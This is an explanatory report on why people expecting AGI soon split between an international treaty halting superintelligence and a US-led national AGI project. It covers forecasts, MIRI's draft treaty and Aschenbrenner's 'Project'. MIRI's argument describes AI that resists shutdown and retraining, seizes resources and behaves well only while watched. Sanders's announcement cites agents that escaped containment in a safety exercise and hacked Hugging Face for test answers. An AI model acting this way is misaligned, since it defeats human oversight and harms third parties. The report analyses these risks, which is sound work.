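# Why people who expect AGI soon disagree about global AI treaties and national AGI projects

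## What short timelines are and what both camps accept

Among people who expect superintelligence within a few years, two opposed policies have serious support. Some want an internationally enforced halt to AI development beyond a set level of capability or computing power. Others think no such agreement can hold. They want a national project, a government-led effort by the United States and its allies to build superintelligence before rival states do. The two groups largely agree on the forecast. Both think the technology could arrive before the decade ends and could go catastrophically wrong.

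Writers use the basic terms loosely. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Short timelines" means expecting AGI, and perhaps superintelligence, within a few years. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result could be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It matters to policy because a government can count chips and cap operations more easily than it can measure intelligence.

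### How AI could compress years of research into months

Short timelines to AGI lead to short timelines to superintelligence through a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

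The modern version needs only a model that can do AI research, rather than Good's all-round genius. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made the best-known case for a national project, laid out the steps in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, codes an experiment, interprets the result and starts again. All of that happens on a computer, so a model can take over the job without doing any physical work, and its developer can then make copies. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred employed by a leading laboratory in 2024. The developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. The copies search for better algorithms, which produce a more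 capable model from the same chips, and that model does the next round of research.

Aschenbrenner estimated that human researchers had been improving algorithms by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. A decade at that rate gives five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. If automated researchers found a decade's worth of improvements in one year, the developer would gain that 100,000-fold improvement on top of AGI, a jump Aschenbrenner compared to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, also noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress in months.

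Several things could slow the loop. Aschenbrenner thought the most important was compute for experiments. Ideas need testing, and 100 million automated researchers would have no more chips to test them on than the people they replaced. He guessed that they would use those chips at least ten times as well, by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments, so a millionfold increase in effort would make progress ten times faster. The last tenth of a researcher's job might also be hard to automate, leaving humans as the bottleneck, which he expected to cause a delay of a couple of years. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. He answered that a millionfold increase in effort would be far larger than the increases that had sustained progress until then.

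The objection he found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, which is hard to explain if research effort matters so much. If they contribute little because they lack chips, automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips too.

### Where expectations stand in December 2026

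Until recently the argument rested mostly on trendlines and economic models, but it is now also supported by a measurement, though a disputable one. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team had internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

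Outsiders have to take much of the case for the doubling on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence outsiders can inspect is weaker. Lorica points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which real research often lacks. Still, one would expect an acceleration to show first in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still defend the view that the pace had not changed, but that the internal data rule it out.

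Doubling the rate of AI progress also requires algorithmic progress to more than double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) is by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She explains that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and researchers speed up only the second factor. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute half an order of magnitude a year, as on Aschenbrenner's 2024 trendlines. If compute keeps growing at that rate, doubling the total from one order of magnitude a year to two requires algorithms to contribute one and a half, three times their old rate. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

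Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, progress rises with the square root of labor:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

A two- to threefold speed-up then requires four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having nine extra colleagues.

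However, the squaring makes the result sensitive to the estimate used. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives a labor gain of about three, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That would still be a large effect, but considerably further from a runaway loop.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies once the company observes or expects overall progress at twice its earlier sustained pace, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After comparing METR's assessment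 with the policy's wording, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a small group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task, which would more than meet the definition of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

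These dates have shifted considerably. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By April, faster progress in coding had led Daniel Kokotajlo to move his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

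METR's assessment was the largest reason for the November shift, so the new dates depend heavily on it and are not independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues now infer an acceleration that their previous model gave less than a 4% chance. That could be a sign of how fast AI is advancing, or a reason to be wary of any model the same people refit in a week. They say they wrote in haste and may have made errors. Still, their different methods give fairly similar dates, mostly between early 2027 and mid-2028.

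Skepticism about such forecasts, once the safe position, has done badly over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public were furthest off, always underestimating progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to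 one of the Millennium problems.

Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A good record over 18 months shows that people with short timelines are not always wrong in the same direction, but it does not prove that the feedback loop will close in the next 12 months.

Aschenbrenner (2024), *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner (2024), *IV. The Project*, put a government AGI project in 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. Many readers at the time thought this wild, but by late 2026 the newest forecasts for automated research gave dates that matched this schedule or were slightly earlier.

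### The premises in common

The two camps agree on more than dates. Lifland and colleagues, who want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, share at least four premises with Aschenbrenner, who wants the democracies to race and win.

1. Superintelligence may be only years away. Neither camp needs certainty about this. A substantial chance is enough to make waiting look reckless. Treaty advocates who answered Aschenbrenner in 2024 allowed a wider range than he did, five to fifteen years, but told readers to plan for the same situation.

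2. It would transform the power of states. Aschenbrenner expects that by the early 2030s superintelligence will probably have made the entire US arsenal obsolete, and that a lead of months could decide a war. Treaty advocates expect an upheaval at least as large, but many of them think the power would end up with the AI systems and not with any government.

3. Private laboratories are not fit to manage it alone. Aschenbrenner complains of poor security, commercial pressure to cut corners, and the prospect of a chief executive with more military power than the president. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one and perhaps the model itself.

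4. Governments will step in. For Aschenbrenner this is mainly a prediction: no state that understood superintelligence would leave it to a startup. For treaty advocates it is closer to a requirement, since only governments can enforce a halt, and they differ among themselves on how likely it is.

### Why these premises do not settle the policy

Someone can accept all four premises and still not know which policy to support. If private laboratories are unfit to build superintelligence, perhaps a government should build it, or perhaps nobody should. If superintelligence would transform the power of states, each state has a reason to get it first and an equally strong reason to make sure no one gets it. The premises establish how much is at stake and how soon, but not how likely either policy is to work.

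A shorter timeline makes both plans less likely to be ready in time, but it doesn't show which one suffers more. If automated AI research arrives at the end of 2027, a treaty would have about a year to go from proposal to signatures to working inspections, among governments that have barely started talking. A national project would have the same year to gather its researchers, secure its buildings against foreign spies and find alignment methods good enough to trust with a system smarter than its overseers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions in such a period will come faster than human institutions can handle, leaving both diplomats and project managers no time for slow trial and error.

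The camps disagree about several further questions. One is whether researchers can learn to align or control superintelligence in the time left. Another is how much a lead is worth, meaning the time a rival would need to match the front-runner's current capabilities. A lead might bring a decisive advantage, that is, enough superiority to defeat or dictate to any rival, even a nuclear-armed one, or it might bring much less. A third question is how rivals, above all China, would act if they saw themselves losing such a race. The camps also disagree about verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance. A state might attempt a breakout, in which it leaves the agreement or secretly violates it and races for superintelligence, and verification might or might not expose this early enough for the others to respond.

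## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

Advocates of a halt think nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because whoever builds it will lose control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought this argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that spent two decades on technical alignment research and has since turned mostly to policy. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI (quoted in Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

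The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the aims its developers intend, or how to stop one that doesn't.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it.
3. Companies could build one within a few years, and learning to control one will probably take much longer.
4. A state therefore gains nothing by building it first, and puts every other state in mortal danger by trying.

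It follows that every state has a reason to stop everyone from building superintelligence, itself included, until someone has solved the problem of control.

### Why the builder would lose too

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, gives the reasoning behind these premises. Companies want AI that can finish long, complicated projects. Such a system has to keep adjusting its plans around unexpected obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does, without any human-like desires, when an opponent blocks its attack. For a superintelligence that does the same, people who try to switch it off or retrain it are obstacles too, because a system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. Energy, raw materials and computing power also help with nearly any goal. A superintelligence could therefore wipe people out without malice if its goal didn't include them and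 it could outmaneuver them.

MIRI doubts that developers could supply a better goal with present methods, because they don't write a model's goals themselves. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behavior scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the model has. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but produced people who like sugar, because sweetness was once a good sign of nutrition. Those people went on to invent junk food. Training could likewise produce a stand-in for the intended goal, and once the system is clever enough to find new ways of satisfying the stand-in, those ways could fail to serve the intended goal.

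Testing would not settle whether an AI system is aligned. A system too weak to take over may behave well because it is aligned, or because misbehaving wouldn't work. The first informative test comes when the system could take over, and if it fails that test, people will have no chance to run another.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. They think it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds artificial superintelligence, because none of them would be able to control it.

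Many worried researchers give much lower probabilities. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, cite estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

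A 10% chance of catastrophe is still a good reason to want a halt, but it gives a leader less reason to stop alone than a 90% chance does. A leader who believes the risk is 90% has no reason to race even if rivals do. At 10%, the builder survives nine times in ten and may end up dominating the world, so a leader might prefer that gamble to letting a rival take it. Each state then wants everyone to stop but doesn't want to be the only one that stops. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, from May 2026, similarly describes the race as a coordination problem in which the benefits of AI are real and states fear falling behind. The lower the estimated danger, the more a treaty depends on each side being able to check on the other.

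The same reasoning explains why advocates want a worldwide agreement, not just caution from the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without binding other countries, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

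### Bensinger's reply to Aschenbrenner

Rob Bensinger, the main writer of *The Problem*, had already made this case to the other camp in June 2024, when he replied to Aschenbrenner's essays. He began with three points of agreement, all close to the premises the camps still share. He agreed that superintelligence was probably not far off, although he found many holes in Aschenbrenner's arguments for this. He also agreed that a mistake with it could kill everyone, and that the AI companies were not serious about the danger and needed to make guarding their secrets a top priority. He praised Aschenbrenner's candor, since public writing on the subject usually played down the stakes.

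Aschenbrenner and Bensinger disagreed about whether alignment is tractable. Aschenbrenner had admitted that "muddling through" was in some sense a terrible plan, but thought it might be the only one available. Bensinger answered that controllable superintelligence was far more speculative than superintelligence. He thought a country that started building superintelligence had found a way to make a doomsday device, and would sooner or later make a fatal error that destroyed it and the rest of the world. He allowed that superintelligence might someday be more than a doomsday device, if it were 50 or 150 years away and the field knew what it was doing.

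Bensinger wanted the US government to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans. If some governments weren't convinced yet, they could start by confining frontier development to a limited number of computing clusters under shared monitoring, with the same terms for every signatory and no exceptions for governments. People could still rent chips there and adapt free models. The purpose was to keep governments able to shut development down later.

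Bensinger considered a ban easier to achieve than a successful national project. He argued that a project needs major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field where progress had been slower than forecasters expected. It also needs a huge bureaucracy, which will inevitably employ people with mistaken ideas about AI, to recognize the right answers and act on them precisely. He compared this to opening a combination lock with thirty digits. He also thought the project called for a strange kind of government, farsighted enough to grasp what superintelligence could do yet willing to stake its own existence on building it. A ban, by contrast, needs governments to prohibit something, which they do all the time, often by copying one another's laws. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of MIRI's treaty, the speaker said that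 racing to beat China would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

This comparison is somewhat too kind to the ban. Governments pass prohibitions easily, but they have much more trouble making every other government observe the same prohibition for decades while the forbidden thing gets cheaper to make. Bensinger's point about room for error is stronger. A project that gets alignment almost right may still end in catastrophe, whereas a treaty that sets its limits too low loses some useful technology. (A treaty that sets them too high is another matter.)

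Bensinger and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about China. Bensinger thought its government had shown little interest in AGI and would fear being left far behind more than it would welcome a race. Aschenbrenner expected the same fear to wreck any treaty, since governments that took superintelligence seriously would conclude that a lag of months could become permanent. Much may depend on whether governments come to believe only that superintelligence is powerful, which would give them a reason to race, or also that nobody can control it, which would give them a reason to sign a treaty.

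### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in May 2025, compares the two policies with two others. In "Off Switch and Halt", governments first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later use them, possibly for decades. "US National Project" is the team's version of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the government also keeps the technology away from terrorists and uses its lead to gain control over everyone else's AI. "Light-Touch" is roughly the world of 2025, where companies keep developing AI with little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced projects.

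The team rated each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe. "Lock-in" means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

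These ratings are the team's own judgments, which it says follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They also assume each scenario is already under way, so the Halt gets a low rating for loss of control because the halt is already in place. The team mentions the difficulty of achieving a halt only in a separate list of drawbacks, where it also concedes that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

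A reader who thinks a halt is out of reach has to compare the remaining rows, where the national project does no better than Light-Touch on loss of control, better on misuse, and worse on war and lock-in. Even that reader would need to reject some of these ratings before preferring the project.

The team saw too little political will for a halt in 2025, so it mainly asked governments to build the Off Switch and keep a halt possible. People who don't expect misaligned superintelligence might also support this, because the same powers would help against terrorists or a runaway system. One scenario can also lead to another. A country running a national project might become alarmed and stop, or it might win the race and impose a halt on everyone else. The team prefers an early agreement among many countries, because a halt imposed by one victor would give that victor far more unchecked power.

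### Who would sign, and on what terms

Scher and colleagues turned the preferred scenario into a draft text of fifteen articles in November 2025. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto the technical body that proposes the detailed rules. Other countries can join as parties, and the Council can admit new members on terms left to negotiation. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China. Those that did would keep access to AI chips, while the others would face export controls and possibly sanctions.

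An earlier design gave the two powers much less control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's companion website, proposed an international agency under a council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and elected countries would hold the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the other members could have outvoted the United States and China together. Either government is more likely to sign the November draft, but that draft requires the Council's consensus for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each of them to keep watching the other with its own intelligence services.

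Under the halt, people could keep using existing models and owners could keep their chips, although large clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. Small training runs would need no permission, and medium-sized ones would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft prohibits anything above a cap set slightly below the training compute of strong models from 2025, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. It also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, because good enough methods could allow even a small run to produce a dangerous model.

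The focus on training is becoming outdated. The drafters hoped to stop before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. They warned that once such systems existed, an agreement would also have to control how people run them, which requires more invasive measures. METR's finding that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that such systems are near, if they don't already exist. A treaty signed in 2027 might well have to restrict how people run existing models too.

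Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch six stages as one possible path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then set up secure lines of communication, warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems. After that they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The agreement would take effect only at the fourth stage. The fifth would be for research on alignment and the social effects of superintelligence, and the world would build superintelligence in the sixth.

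The stages have no dates. The notes to the earlier draft advise against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of control. If automated AI research is a year away, there probably isn't time for such steps, but it's hard to see two rival governments skipping them.

Since nobody knows how much compute is safe, the draft allows the limits to change. The head of the technical body can change them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also amend the agreement by consensus, without a vote of the other parties. All parties would meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

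The agreement has no end date. A state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from older arms treaties. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may still act against it, using force as a last resort.

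The drafters are thinking of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Still, a US government would have to tell its voters that leaving the AI treaty meant surrendering the country's data centers. The earlier draft has the same clause, and its writers admit in that draft that they are not well versed in international law.

### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own proposal. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no way around it. They also admit that the halt could fail. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of dropping the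 agreement and building it themselves.

The treaty could also make authoritarian rule easier. A government that centralizes AI infrastructure, monitors training runs and tracks researchers could abuse those powers. To reduce this risk, the drafters propose narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. But they mainly argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, with little to prevent them from holding power permanently.

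That reply assumes alignment succeeds, which the drafters consider unlikely. It works best against people who expect superintelligence to be fairly easy to control, because they have the most reason to worry about who controls it. They might answer that an elected government should hold that power, as advocates of a national project propose.

### Support beyond MIRI

Many supporters of a prohibition are not committed to MIRI's version of it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, argues for one on national security grounds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that existing security arrangements assume humans control the most dangerous weapons, and that superintelligence would make this assumption false by acting on its own objectives. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate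 an international agreement. He counts more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and Canada who have warned of the threat and called for binding limits.

Some people think great-power rivalry rules out such a treaty. Miotti replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But a halt would have to work better than nonproliferation has, because the argument for it is that the world would not survive even one superintelligence. The world has so far survived several new nuclear powers. As Scher and colleagues point out, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

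The broadest show of support for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks. Miotti names among the supporters Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some of this breadth comes from what the Statement leaves open. People can sign it whether they expect alignment to take three years or three generations to solve. The Statement is good evidence that the idea of a ban appeals across party lines, but only weak evidence that the signers would accept chip inspections or a veto for Beijing.

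The idea reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to pursue international agreements. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the ban covers any system capable of disempowering humanity. It also covers AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI than to superintelligence.

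Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill had. Sanders's announcement cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. The bill has not become law. It would bind American companies before any foreign ones, and MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain only about six months.

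### How the halt would end, and whether it could begin

Some critics who share MIRI's fears complain that its treaty has no plan for ending the halt. They argue that the halt would also stop much of the research that might make AI safe, since alignment experiments benefit from capable models, large amounts of computing power and, increasingly, AI research assistants. A halt lasting decades would also give governments more time to change their minds, and some of these critics report that such agreements often break down in war games. These critics would rather let AI advance under international supervision, as in the proposal called "Plan A".

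The charge is only partly fair, because Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build it. The technical body could also authorize larger experiments for safety research unless either government objected. The drafters don't trust AI to solve alignment, because early AGI may not be able to do so quickly, and systems that could may be too dangerous to use.

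The draft is much vaguer about who decides whether the conditions have been met. In practice, the American and Chinese governments would decide, and either could keep the halt in place indefinitely by withholding consent. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, so the two rivals might have to sustain their agreement for that long, which would be difficult.

The halt may also never begin, because a treaty needs the United States, China and eventually almost every other country to accept that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Steering a national project requires persuading only one government, and making that government even slightly more careful does some good. Partial success is worth much less with a treaty, since a single serious defector can undo the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government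 was worried enough to agree to one.

MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until it appears. A crisis, a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers could produce it. This is true of many policies, but it is no reason to expect political will to appear before superintelligence does.

Bensinger gave a better answer in 2024 when he argued that a national project needs much of the same persuasion. To build superintelligence without disaster, the US government would first have to understand the dangers thoroughly, and it would then have good reason to seek a ban with its allies. His answer depends on how large the danger is. One participant in that discussion observed that staking everything on worldwide agreement looks like the bigger risk if the chance of catastrophe is about 5%, but the national project does if the chance is 90%. Someone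 who holds the higher figure can think a treaty very unlikely and still work for it, because on that estimate a national project would probably end in disaster even with full funding and political support.

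## The case for a national AGI project

Aschenbrenner's case starts from his belief that researchers can work out how to control superintelligence as they go. If he is right, superintelligence will be a weapon under its owner's control, so it matters enormously who owns it. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that it would give its owner a decisive advantage and that China had a realistic path to it.

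### Why coming first would matter

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead, and included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in dust storms. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then give a country as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

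Unlike Iraq, a nuclear-armed country facing defeat could threaten to use its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks a lead of even a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The leader could have vastly superhuman systems while its rival still had roughly human-level ones, and might shut down the rival's forces by hacking alone.

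Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. Robots programmed to obey would do neither, so a ruler who controlled them might never fall. He says he prefers democracy partly because he doesn't know which values are right, and wants people to remain able to correct their mistakes.

### How China could catch up

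When Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, many people in the field had stopped worrying about China. American export controls limited its access to chips, and its models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs. He thought China could still compete by building more power plants and stealing algorithms.

China could already make chips with the same generation of manufacturing technology used for Nvidia's A100, a chip that was then a few years old. Huawei's equivalent gave perhaps a half or a third as much performance per dollar, but a determined government could afford the difference. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter constraint on the largest clusters, which might need 100 gigawatts each. In the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States' entire supply.

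American laboratories would probably have better algorithms, and he guessed that this advantage could be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But someone could explain the most important ideas in an hour-long call. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would do even more damage. If the model could automate AI research, China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

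Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, later investigated how easy such theft would be. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and argued that the United States would have no lead until the laboratories fixed their security. One of the operators described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a key component of the data center, which was worth about $2 billion. The center's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months.

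Readers cannot check much of this because most of the witnesses are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out many details at the witnesses' request or for security. But people with different politics share the worry. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and that the laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Speaking as a private citizen, he concluded that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their weights and secrets. So a person can accept Aschenbrenner's account of the security problem without wanting to race.

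### What The Project would be

Aschenbrenner calls his proposed national project "The Project" and compares it to the Manhattan Project, but the government would not necessarily own the laboratories or employ their researchers. In *IV. The Project*, he imagines a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud companies would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. The laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

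A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centers against sabotage or attack. Allies would join too. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and other democracies would bring their industry. Aschenbrenner models this alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against anyone without each other's consent.

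The government would keep military uses to itself, but companies could sell civilian products once the initial danger had passed. Boeing similarly built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner concedes that even this arrangement would give private companies an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

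### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner wrote that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", and he based his prediction of a national project largely on the response to Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in power seemed to take the disease seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected the government to start taking AI seriously in the same late, clumsy and sudden way. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI laboratories.

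Aschenbrenner also thinks The Project should happen, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options. This claim needs separate support, because the US government might take over the laboratories and do it badly, or leave them alone when it should step in. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he trusts startups even less and thinks regulation is too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

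Aschenbrenner's prediction that a government AGI project is inevitable makes his case for one look stronger than it is. If a project is inevitable, it makes sense to start early and run it well, and there seems little point in discussing alternatives. But his evidence suggests only that a frightened government will do something drastic, as it did when it shut the country down in 2020. If an AI system hacked its power grid, a government might prefer to stop AI development rather than take charge of it.

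### Why he thinks an early treaty would fail

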